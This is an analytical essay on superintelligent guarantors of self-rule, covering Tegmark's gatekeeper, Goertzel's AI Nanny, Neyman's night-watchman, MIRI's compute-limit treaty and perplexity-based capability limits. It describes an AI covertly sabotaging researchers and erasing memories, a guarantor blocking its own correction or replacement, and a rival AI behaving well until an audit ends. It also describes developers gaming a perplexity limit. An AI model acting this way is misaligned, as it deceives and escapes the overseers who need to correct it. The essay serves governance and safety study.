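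### When persuasion works like conquest

Ramsahoye revisits Nozick's scheme with advanced AI in mind and sorts possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how open their borders are. Nozick's hope requires strong cultures and open borders. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one culture may absorb the rest. If borders are closed, people cannot leave their communities, which either keep their cultures or slowly lose them and stagnate.

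The fear that one culture will take over comes from how AI might strengthen persuasion. Ramsahoye describes propaganda fitted to each person's psychological weaknesses, and gradual steering of a population's values that its members would experience as voluntary. Nozick could allow missionaries and forbid imperialists because he assumed that talking to people is different from forcing them. With persuasion this strong, it may be hard to tell whether a community is talking to people or forcing them.

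Ramsahoye therefore wants the wider order to contain expansionist cultures, and thinks this is possible only if defences against manipulation are reliably better than the means of manipulating people. If they aren't, such cultures would have to be excluded from the order or even eliminated. This goes far beyond Bader's framework, in which would-be conquerors can live undisturbed until they act. The guarantor would judge a culture by how persuasive it might become, and a successful religion or an unusually good argument could look much like a threat.

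In a subsection of the same article, Aaron Aggarwal describes the "symmetry problem". A community that closes its borders and filters its information is harder to absorb, but these measures also trap its members, silence dissent and cut it off from moral ideas that come from elsewhere. Opening it up again exposes it to absorption. Aggarwal adds that communities may adopt such defences under pressure from one another, without a central authority imposing them. A selective defence that stops manipulation but lets people and ordinary argument through would solve the problem, but Aggarwal treats whether one is possible as an open empirical question.

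Alexander's rules can be read as an attempt at such a defence. UniGov blocks the unwanted broadcast and requires the children's class. But to do this, it must decide for everybody which information is contamination and which is education.

Ramsahoye would allow "non-violent, strategically targeted interventions" to dismantle an illiberal regime that uses the promise of non-interference to trap its members. This seems more than the problem usually requires. The guarantor could instead ensure that members who want to leave can do so, without taking the community away from those who like the regime. The broader power is easier to defend where rulers have learned to stop people from wanting to leave, because ensuring that they can leave then achieves nothing. Ramsahoye's scenarios are conceptual and include no estimate of how likely that is.

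### What it takes to enforce an exit right

Enforcing an exit right can require the guarantor to act inside the domain, not just at its border. Suppose a woman in the domain of ten million lives in a remote town whose elders won't let her go. If they have locked her in, she can't get to an embassy in the capital. The guarantor needs a way to hear from her that the elders can't block. It then has to fetch her or make them open the door, and afterwards it has to protect her parents and sisters from reprisals.

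A person who wants to leave her community also needs somewhere to go. Nozick's emigrants can always imagine another world, but real communities may turn newcomers away, and a right to leave is little use to someone nobody will admit. Alexander's solution is a neutral capital, run by UniGov, that accepts everyone. If no human community volunteers, the guarantor would have to found a new one or compel an existing one to take her in.

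So a non-interference guarantee with an enforceable exit right already has an exception, which applies when a resident asks to leave. The resident decides whether to invoke it, and outsiders cannot do so merely because they disapprove of the town.

But the guarantor still has to decide whether an answer is sincere. If the woman says she is happy where she is, she may mean it, or she may be frightened, or the elders may have raised her so that leaving is unthinkable. If the guarantor accepts everyone's word that they don't want to leave, it will abandon the people under the tightest control. If it investigates why they say so, it has to judge how communities form their members' minds, which the exit right was supposed to make unnecessary.

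Requests to leave can also be granted too easily. A suspected murderer might ask to leave the night before the trial, or someone might ask to leave after signing a contract to stay for ten years in return for expensive training. Nozick would hold people to such contracts, as Bader points out, but the argument from utopia makes the right to leave unrestricted. A drafter could probably find a tolerable compromise on contracts, such as letting the community seek repayment but not make the person stay. The suspect's case is harder, because a government could charge anyone it wanted to keep.

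The guarantor's own influence is another danger. In the Archipelago, the protecting power runs the capital and teaches every child about the alternatives, always starting with the capital. A superintelligence in that role might make the capital so comfortable, or the lessons so persuasive, that most communities emptied within a generation. This would involve no coercion, but it would be uncomfortably close to Walzer's chemical in the water supply. Human teachers and a published text that the communities have agreed on might be safer.

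To protect infants, the guarantor must act without a request, and somebody has to write down what parents may not do. Alexander admits there is "no perfect, elegant solution here".

### The three cases under minimal rules

In case A, the soldiers break the exit rule by closing the border, whatever the death toll. The guarantor may then open the border and carry out anyone who wants to leave. This is much better for the minority than an absolute promise not to interfere, but it may be slow. Suppose the minority numbers 500,000, the guarantor can evacuate 10,000 people a day, and the soldiers keep killing 1,000 a day. The evacuation would take about 45 days, and about 45,000 people would die during it. A superintelligence could perhaps move everyone in an afternoon, or hold the soldiers off while it worked. But it may hold them off only if the rule covers people who are still at home and have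 not yet asked to leave.

Even if the evacuation works perfectly, the government has got rid of the minority, and the guarantor has helped by transporting them. Walzer would treat such an expulsion as a ground for intervention in itself. An exit right protects people who want to leave, but most of the minority probably want to stay without being killed. To protect them at home, the guarantor needs a rule against killing inside communities, and the minimal rules don't include one.

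If any rule covers Case C, it is the rule on externalities. Alexander's example is carbon, which accumulates steadily and which outsiders can measure. The risk from a pathogen is much harder to measure, and somebody would have to inspect the laboratory to estimate it. A guarantor that preferred to stay outside could wait for an outbreak and close the border, but then the guarantor itself would be stopping people who want to leave. It could let them leave after a period of isolation, which would at least keep the delay short.

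The rules work worst in case B. The laboratory that is training a rival superintelligence has attacked no one and is holding no one captive. Bader's framework would protect its staff even if they openly hoped to rule the world, because it protects imperialists until they act. Waiting is usually safe with human conquerors, because armies take time to assemble and a much stronger guarantor can turn them back. But a rival superintelligence may be able to defeat the guarantor by the time it first breaks the rule against conquest.

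## Forbidding only the construction of a rival superintelligence

A guarantor can avoid that danger if its promise lets it stop the laboratory before the rival exists. Many people who otherwise want a guarantor not to interfere would allow this exception. After a massacre or an epidemic, a guarantor can still keep its promises to everyone else, but a rival might leave it unable to keep any of them. The exception can appeal even to someone who values non-interference above everything else, because it protects the guarantee of non-interference.

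This reasoning assumes that a rival might well be worse for the domain than the guarantor, and that the guarantor could not contain a bad rival once it appeared. A rival could also be friendly, make the same promises and keep them better. Supporters of the ban can accept this and still support it if they think that a laboratory can't show in advance which kind of rival it is building, and that a mistake would be permanent.

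### Three designs

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes the purest version, a gatekeeper whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. Tegmark introduces it to fix a problem in an otherwise attractive society. Humans there run their own affairs, but their technology keeps improving until it produces a superintelligence that takes over. The gatekeeper's makers build in its goal so firmly that it keeps the goal while improving itself.

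The superintelligence might start gently, by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it might discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark suggests that it could use nanotechnology to erase their progress from their memories and computers, and that almost nobody would notice.

If the guarantor closes a laboratory openly, residents know what rule they live under and can argue about whether it applied the rule correctly. They can't do that if it secretly edits their memories or steers their opinions, though this is less disruptive in one sense, since the researchers keep their jobs and their laboratory. A drafter who cares about self-rule should probably still prefer an open ban.

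The gatekeeper is indifferent to everything else humans do, including causing great suffering or dying out. In case A it lets the soldiers keep killing, and in case C it ignores the pathogen.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a busier and more temporary guardian. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wants to delay the Singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence with an unpredictable outcome, until people have worked out how to make it go well. The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it these goals:

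- It strongly resists changing its own goals.
- It strongly resists rapid changes to its own general intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, housing and computers.
- It prevents the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
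- It strongly resists doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It stays open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

The ban on threatening technologies doesn't mention AI, and how much it forbids depends on the other goals on the list. A gatekeeper needs to stop only work that would produce another superintelligence. A Nanny that must also abolish disease and scarcity could treat an encryption system that blocked its surveillance, or a weapon that disabled its robots, as a threat. A hands-off guarantor based on this design should therefore omit the welfare goals. Tegmark compares the Nanny to the protector god, which intervenes discreetly to make people happier, and says the main difference is that the Nanny doesn't hide.

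Goertzel argues from five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
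5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel treats the last premise as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain. That judgement explains the 200-year limit, although Goertzel admits the number is somewhat arbitrary. If people still haven't solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the Nanny again. If they solve them after 20 years, Goertzel tells them to be patient for another 180, although a duty to hand over "within" 200 years would seem to allow an earlier date. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds back the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise.

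Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025) adds peacekeeping and several other duties to the ban on rivals. The system would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman thinks that if England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving up parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way, nobody today should honour it, because its signatories could not have known what they were trading. The system would also prevent AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent and block extortion in negotiations between countries. One reader thought these additions would keep governments from accepting the proposal, because they rely on hard bargaining and would not give it up.

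A drafter who wants only the ban on rivals can leave all of that out, but it is worth keeping the choice Neyman gives the guarantor between preventing a dangerous training run and auditing the result.

### A ceiling that can rise

Tegmark reports the objection that a gatekeeper would leave technological progress "forever stymied". If settling the cosmos requires the help of a superintelligence, humanity might never leave the Solar System. The gatekeeper improves itself but forbids every other superintelligence, no matter how far ahead it gets.

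Neyman's guarantor avoids much of this problem because it forbids only AIs that it could not safely allow. Suppose capability can be measured on a single scale, and the guarantor permits any AI up to a tenth of its own level. When the guarantor is at 100, a laboratory may build an AI that reaches 10. If the guarantor improves itself to 1,000, the laboratory may build one that reaches 100, the guarantor's own former level. The residents can keep making progress, although they never catch up.

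Self-improvement takes resources, and Neyman suggests that the system could earn them by participating ethically in the world economy. But if it is far more capable than its customers, a system meant only to prevent a rival could end up owning much of the domain without breaking any rule about interference.

Goertzel rules out rapid self-improvement because nobody knows how to make a system keep its goals while it radically rewrites itself, and he thinks the problem may not be fully solvable. A Nanny that changes little stays close to what its makers tested. The night-watchman keeps its lead, but any upgrade might damage the promise the residents depend on.

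Keeping the Nanny's abilities nearly fixed is also dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project would reach the frontier and the less time the other side would have to respond. In one worked example, the two powers can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The model is about countries, but a Nanny that barely improves for 200 years also keeps the frontier nearly fixed. As a compromise, the Nanny could improve slowly, with humans testing each new version before it takes over. Goertzel's wording permits this, since it rules out only rapid change.

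### Case B, from detection to prevention

In case B, the guarantor first has to notice that the laboratory is training a rival. For a sense of scale, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drafted the agreement. It measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that performs up to 990 trillion operations a second.

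A laboratory with 1,000 of these chips, all running at full speed, would reach that limit in about twelve days. Building a superintelligence might take far more computation, or less if someone finds better methods. Either way, a guarantor that starts looking only when the run begins may have very little time. As long as dangerous training still needs rare hardware, the guarantor would do better to track the chips, which is less intrusive than watching people.

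The guarantor could next warn the laboratory, as Neyman's system would warn an invader. If it also warns the domain's government, the government can close the project under its own law, and the guarantor won't have to use its exception. But the laboratory might respond to the warning by copying its work and scattering the copies, so the guarantor would presumably want to know how to find them before it gives the warning.

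The laboratory may reply that its AI is harmless and ask for an audit. Goertzel compares the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison suggests that the guarantor could supervise the researchers, but it gives less assurance about the AI they are building. A rival as capable as the guarantor may be able to behave well until the audit ends. The guarantor therefore has to examine the AI during training, as Neyman suggests it might, and stop the run while the guarantor is still clearly more capable.

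If the laboratory refuses an audit or fails it, the guarantor can disable the chips or cut off the power. It shouldn't need to hurt anyone, and it can then leave. But the researchers will still know what they learned, so it must keep watching in case they start again. Erasing their memories, as the gatekeeper does, would solve this problem, but most residents would surely find that appalling.

### A judge in its own cause

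The same ban also protects the guarantor's position. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in a 2026 conference version of the MIRI agreement, mention the prevention of competing AIs as a reason why a hostile AI might deliberately wipe out humanity. A loyal guarantor and a self-serving one would both want to stop the laboratory, so watching the guarantor do it tells the residents very little. By Bayes' rule,

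*odds of loyalty afterwards* = *odds before* × *P(stops the rival | loyal)* / *P(stops the rival | self-serving)*.

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change.

In reply to a related worry, Goertzel argues that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. Goertzel adds that the standard argument for power-seeking AI assumes competition among rough equals, which the Nanny would not face. This may be right about greed, but a machine needs no greed to suppress a rival that would stop it from achieving its goals. It will defend slightly wrong goals in the same way.

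Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make the guarantor's decision wrong. A police force also has an interest in preventing private armies, and most people are glad that it does. But a police force answers to courts and can lose its powers. Neyman considers dividing the guarantor's work so that one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within its powers, and a third acts. In another version, an American night-watchman and a Chinese one oversee each other. Neyman leaves open what happens when they disagree, for instance over Taiwan. The two might also share flaws if their makers used similar training methods.

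Residents could learn more from conduct that would be against the interests of a self-serving guarantor. For example, the guarantor could publish its audit standard in advance and approve every AI that meets it, including AIs that make the guarantor less necessary. Handing over power on a fixed date would also be good evidence of loyalty, but residents would have to wait 200 years for it.

In Neyman's proposal, an audit checks that the new AI won't do anything the night-watchman would want to prevent, including removing the night-watchman's ability to protect the world. An AI built to correct or replace a faulty night-watchman would therefore probably fail the audit, however good it was.

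### If the guarantor is flawed

Goertzel imagines a critic who asks what happens if someone discovers a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake. His whole reply is "Oops." That is honest, but the problem is serious for any ban on rivals, because the ban prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence, which might be the only thing capable of correcting the first.

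The value of this ban depends on how many rivals people would otherwise build, and how carefully. Let *f* be the chance that the guarantor is disastrously flawed and *b* the chance that any one rival is. If people would build only one rival, and it would replace the guarantor, the ban makes disaster less likely only when *f* < *b*. A careful repair team could easily get *b* below *f*, and the ban would then make disaster more likely.

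Now suppose that without the ban, *n* laboratories would each build a superintelligence, that their flaws are independent, and that one bad system is enough to ruin the domain. The chance that at least one is bad is

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

If *b* is 5 per cent and *n* is 20, this comes to about 64 per cent. The ban would then be worth having even if the guarantor were several times more likely to be flawed than any one rival. But this assumes that the sound systems can't restrain the flawed ones. If they can, a world with several superintelligences may be safer than a world with one. Nobody knows whether they can, and people's opinions about the ban will tend to depend on their guesses.

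Drafters can give humans a procedure for amending or retiring the guarantor, and let them build a replacement under that procedure, so that fixing it doesn't depend on an unauthorised rival. Goertzel's safeguard is to make the Nanny open to criticism. This is weaker because, as Goertzel concedes, the Nanny could misinterpret that goal too.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, raise a more basic objection: a safe Nanny may be as hard to build as a fully aligned AI, one that reliably shares human values. If so, Goertzel's fourth premise is false, and there is less reason to settle for a Nanny. The objection applies even to the gatekeeper, whose goal looks simple. The surest way to prevent a rival is to kill everyone who could build one. To interfere "as little as necessary", the gatekeeper would have to understand human values well enough to know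 that killing people is a much bigger interference than closing a laboratory, and that erasing memories is a bigger one than it looks.

Goertzel finds it "wholly implausible" that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that stays friendly through radical self-improvement, because the Nanny doesn't have to preserve its goals through such changes. This is a fair answer to the claim that the Nanny is harder to build, but it doesn't show that building one is easy. It also doesn't apply to Neyman's design, which does improve itself. Neyman assumes a world in which people have basically learned to train AIs they can trust. One reader replied that in such a world it might be better to build a superintelligence that maximises flourishing. But that would settle the future at once, whereas Neyman's guarantor is meant to keep the peace while humans decide what they want.

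### Bans that humans enforce

If humans could prevent superintelligence by themselves, they would not need a gatekeeper, and no AI would have to judge its own rivals. The MIRI agreement aims to let humans do this. It defines a superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it would prohibit the guarantor too.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. The 2026 conference paper and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide from May of that year, keep the same main limits:

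| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | more than 10²² operations | needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | more than 10²³ operations | prohibited |
| Any training | more than 10²⁴ operations | prohibited |
| Owning AI chips | a cluster equal to more than 16 H100s | must be in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just below the limit could not easily train a prohibited model. The limits are strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and prefer to err on the side of caution. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical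 thresholds. Among those four, the thresholds for an outright ban on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

The draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a laboratory intended. A guarantor's exception clause could use the same presumption, since residents can check whether a laboratory exceeded a numerical limit more easily than they can check a superintelligence's opinion about danger. But the clause would also cover large training runs that are harmless.

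An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run that needs approval. Members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tries to build a superintelligence and, in an emergency or after the alternatives have failed, carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks against it. According to MIRI, the attackers would have to state their reasons publicly, minimise harm to others and stop once the dangerous activity stops. These conditions would be sensible for a guarantor too.

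The ban would still serve the interests of those who enforce it. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, and the agreement would deny dangerous hardware to countries that didn't join. But the two countries would have reason to check each other, members would review the terms every three years, and a country could withdraw with twelve months' notice. People could therefore correct a bad ban, whereas they may be unable to correct a gatekeeper. But they could also abandon a good ban or fail to detect a secret project. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

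*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, revised April 2025) relies less on agreement. It proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea in AI Frontiers, argues that major powers would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures can turn this impulse into deterrence.

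Under this scheme, every state is the judge in its own case, but none is supreme. The threat of retaliation gives each a reason to be careful, though a mistaken attack could still start a war. The scheme depends on states being able to damage each other's projects, so it could not restrain a guarantor far stronger than everyone else. It is mainly a way to manage the years before such a guarantor exists.

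A ban on building a rival superintelligence becomes harder to keep narrow as AI methods improve, whether humans or a superintelligence impose it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a cluster of sixteen has the capacity of 48 to 160 such PCs. If the trend continued, a single PC could do what that cluster can do today within about five years. Inspectors would then have to monitor homes as well as data centres.

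The agreement therefore restricts research as well as hardware. It would ban or control work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while permitting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check compliance with such restrictions, but leaves open which research they should cover. A guarantor in case B would also have difficulty deciding this. A clever enough laboratory may evade a guarantor that polices only large clusters of chips, but if the guarantor also polices research, some of the domain's mathematicians and computer scientists will need its permission to work.

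## A technology ceiling as the price of self-rule

A guarantor that decides which mathematicians may work is interfering in the domain. Supporters of a technology ceiling hope to avoid this by having the domain give up certain technologies in advance. The domain's own officials make sure that nobody acquires them, and the guarantor acts only if those officials fail. In case B, the laboratory never gets enough chips to train a rival, and in case C, the group can't get the equipment to make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody then has to decide in a hurry whether a particular AI or virus justifies breaking the promise.

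A technology ceiling restricts the residents every year, including the years in which nothing would have gone wrong without it. How much self-rule they keep depends on who set the ceiling and who can lift it.

### Four kinds of ceiling

A *revocable* ceiling is one that residents choose themselves and can repeal by an ordinary vote. It limits their self-rule no more than a speed limit does, but the guarantor can rely on it only as long as the residents want it. A ceiling that the guarantor would stop them from repealing is not revocable, so any ceiling can be classified by what would happen if the residents voted to abolish it.

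An *entrenched* ceiling is one that the founders choose and make binding on later generations, as Germany's constitution, for example, does with the principle of human dignity by putting it beyond amendment. Later generations therefore have somewhat less self-rule than the founders did. The domain's own courts can enforce such a ceiling for a long time without help. But if a large majority wants to repeal it, a guarantor that enforces it is upholding the choice of dead residents against the wishes of most living ones.

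Under a *conditional* ceiling, the guarantor offers to defend the domain only if the domain accepts a limit on its technology. States likewise give up weapons by treaty and still govern themselves. Accepting the limit is a bargain if the domain could find another guarantor or manage alone, but it is weak evidence of consent if the domain would otherwise be overrun within a week. The terms also have to stay fixed, because a guarantor that could ban more technologies whenever it liked would decide how much self-rule was left.

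A *dictated* ceiling is one that an outsider imposes without any agreement. Goertzel admits that an AI Nanny might arrive this way, if some party created and installed it without everyone else's permission. The alternative he describes is cooperation between the most powerful governments, but most of the world would still have no say. A dictated ceiling may still be justified, because people outside the domain have a claim not to be killed by experiments inside it, whether or not the residents agree. But its defenders should then argue from the outsiders' safety rather than call the ceiling the residents' choice.

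Real cases can fall between a conditional ceiling and a dictated one. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 under the threat of renewed war. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks and military aircraft, but within a decade the army was secretly testing tanks and training pilots in the Soviet Union. People who don't see a limit as their own will probably help hide violations, so a guarantor has a practical reason to prefer a ceiling that the residents chose.

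### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known people to have chosen their own technology ceiling. They have no central authority on technology. Each church district, usually twenty to forty families, keeps its own largely unwritten code of conduct, the *Ordnung*, and its members reaffirm it twice a year before communion. Neighbouring districts often have different rules about the same machine.

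The Amish judge a device by what it will do to the community, and seldom by whether it is modern. Many districts keep telephones out of the house, where calls might replace visits, but allow a shared one in a shed at the end of the lane. Most refuse electricity from the public grid but accept batteries or compressed air. Members may not own cars, though they may hire a driver. Sometimes a district lets a few people try a device for a while before deciding whether to allow it.

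This ceiling is revocable and leaves the district's self-rule intact. Individual members have less freedom, because baptised adults who persistently break the code face shunning. Mistakes in the code are also easy to correct. If a district was wrong to refuse milk coolers, its farmers lose some money and the district can reconsider in the autumn.

The method does not carry over to case B. If one in a hundred of the more than 2,500 Amish districts adopted television, the others could carry on much as before. But if the same share permitted the training of a rival superintelligence, there would be about 25 places to train one, and the other districts' caution would not protect them. A domain could leave telephones and social media to its villages, but it would need a single ceiling for anything that can harm people in the next village. That ceiling will suit some villages much less well than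 one they wrote themselves.

### Giving up a little or a lot

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case for giving up technology. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from older dangers because their products may be able to copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

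Joy took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, which did not provide for inspectors, and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that relinquishment on Joy's scale would sacrifice cures and other benefits, take something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and leave development to the least scrupulous people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up only narrow applications, such as tiny machines that can reproduce in the wild. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, Kurzweil says the hardest issue is "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable".

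Goertzel doubts that either version can work without something like an AI Nanny. He argues that regulators are too slow for the fine-grained version. Under Joy's version, if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. A guarantor would answer this second objection rather well, because it would protect residents who limit their technology from conquest by neighbours who don't.

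It helps less with deciding how narrow a ban should be. Suppose the residents of a domain want to prevent case C. They could ban all machines that synthesise genes, which inspectors could enforce by looking for the machines, but they would lose a good deal of medicine. Or they could ban only the synthesis of a few hundred dangerous sequences. This would hardly affect medicine, but somebody would have to read every order. In general, a narrower ban deprives the residents of less but requires inspectors to know more about what the residents are doing.

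### Inputs, abilities and the passage of time

Whoever drafts a ceiling has to choose whether to limit inputs, such as chips or laboratory equipment, or abilities, such as what an AI can do. Residents can count inputs themselves, but the same input can produce very different results. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the ability gained from a given amount of computation depends on the training method, and that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, probably now adds more ability per operation than the initial training on text.

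Methods also improve, so a fixed limit on inputs gets looser every year. Let *g* be the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and suppose the drafters set the limit *M* times below the dangerous level. The margin is gone after

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g* years.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain for AI. At that rate, a thousandfold margin lasts a little over six years. To keep ability constant, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year, and after ten years it would be about one sixty-thousandth of its original level.

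Somebody therefore has to revise the limit. If only the guarantor can tighten it, a ceiling the residents chose gradually becomes one the guarantor imposes. If only the residents can, they may put off a painful decision until the safety margin is gone. The founders could write a schedule into the agreement that lowers the limit automatically as measured efficiency rises, and leave the measuring to people whom neither side appoints alone. This would leave the guarantor little discretion, but the limit would still tighten even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

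### An attempt to measure the limit

Limiting abilities directly would avoid much of this, if anyone could measure them well. In late 2026, leaders of two AI companies publicly discussed one such measure while debating how fast AI developers should go. A guarantor's ceiling on AI would need a similar measure.

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards a model's intelligence as coming mostly from its training as a predictor, with other methods harnessing what it learned there. Suppose that a model reads a text of *N* words and gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at place *i*. (Strictly, models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) Then

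log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Developers call the exponent *pretraining loss*, named after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

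Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The proposal does not settle where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on education and technology, took it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His reading seems too harsh for a first proposal, but a guarantor's agreement would have to settle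 those questions.

If the technology ceiling in a protected domain ties the limit on AI to human abilities and also forbids people to enhance their own minds, those abilities may hardly grow, and the limit on AI may never rise.

OpenAI's published scores show how hard it is to place a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked at thirteen OpenAI models tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If somebody in 2025 had set a limit 0.1 below the best model's score, developers would have taken about four and a half years to reach it at the old pace, but less than eight months at the new one.

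Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but thought that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The examples appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply:

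| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. If these scores are right, a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and the test sample was small.

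Kaplan also worries that developers could make the score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could more subtly move a tenth of the probability at every step to a token that never occurs. This would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to log-perplexity, slightly more than the gap of 0.1 in the earlier example. The model would rank real words exactly as before, and its owner could undo the change in a minute.

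Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning, where the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the reply that developers might also use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an *overhang*, a store of discoveries that nobody has used. If someone steals them, or the limit is relaxed too suddenly, AI capabilities could jump close to the level they would have reached without a limit. A domain kept under a ceiling for fifty years might have a very large overhang.

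Kaplan would add other measures to pretraining loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These should make the limit considerably harder to get around, but also harder for ordinary residents to check. Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. In a protected domain the most competent auditor would be the guarantor, so residents would have to take its word for where the limit was. They may be better off with a cruder limit that they can verify themselves.

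Larsen and colleagues still favour the perplexity limit, even on its own, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think outsiders would notice gross cheating, and that developers could then improve the standard. This approach is sensible if people can amend the limit within months. A guarantor whose terms are very hard to change would need a much better measure from the start, or an easy way to replace the measure without reopening the rest of the agreement.

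### Who inspects

Critics can fairly object that a technology ceiling meant to keep the guarantor out gives it a reason to inspect laboratories regularly. *From Slaves to Synths* compares a legal ban on thinking machines to the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against such machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and warns that prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore.

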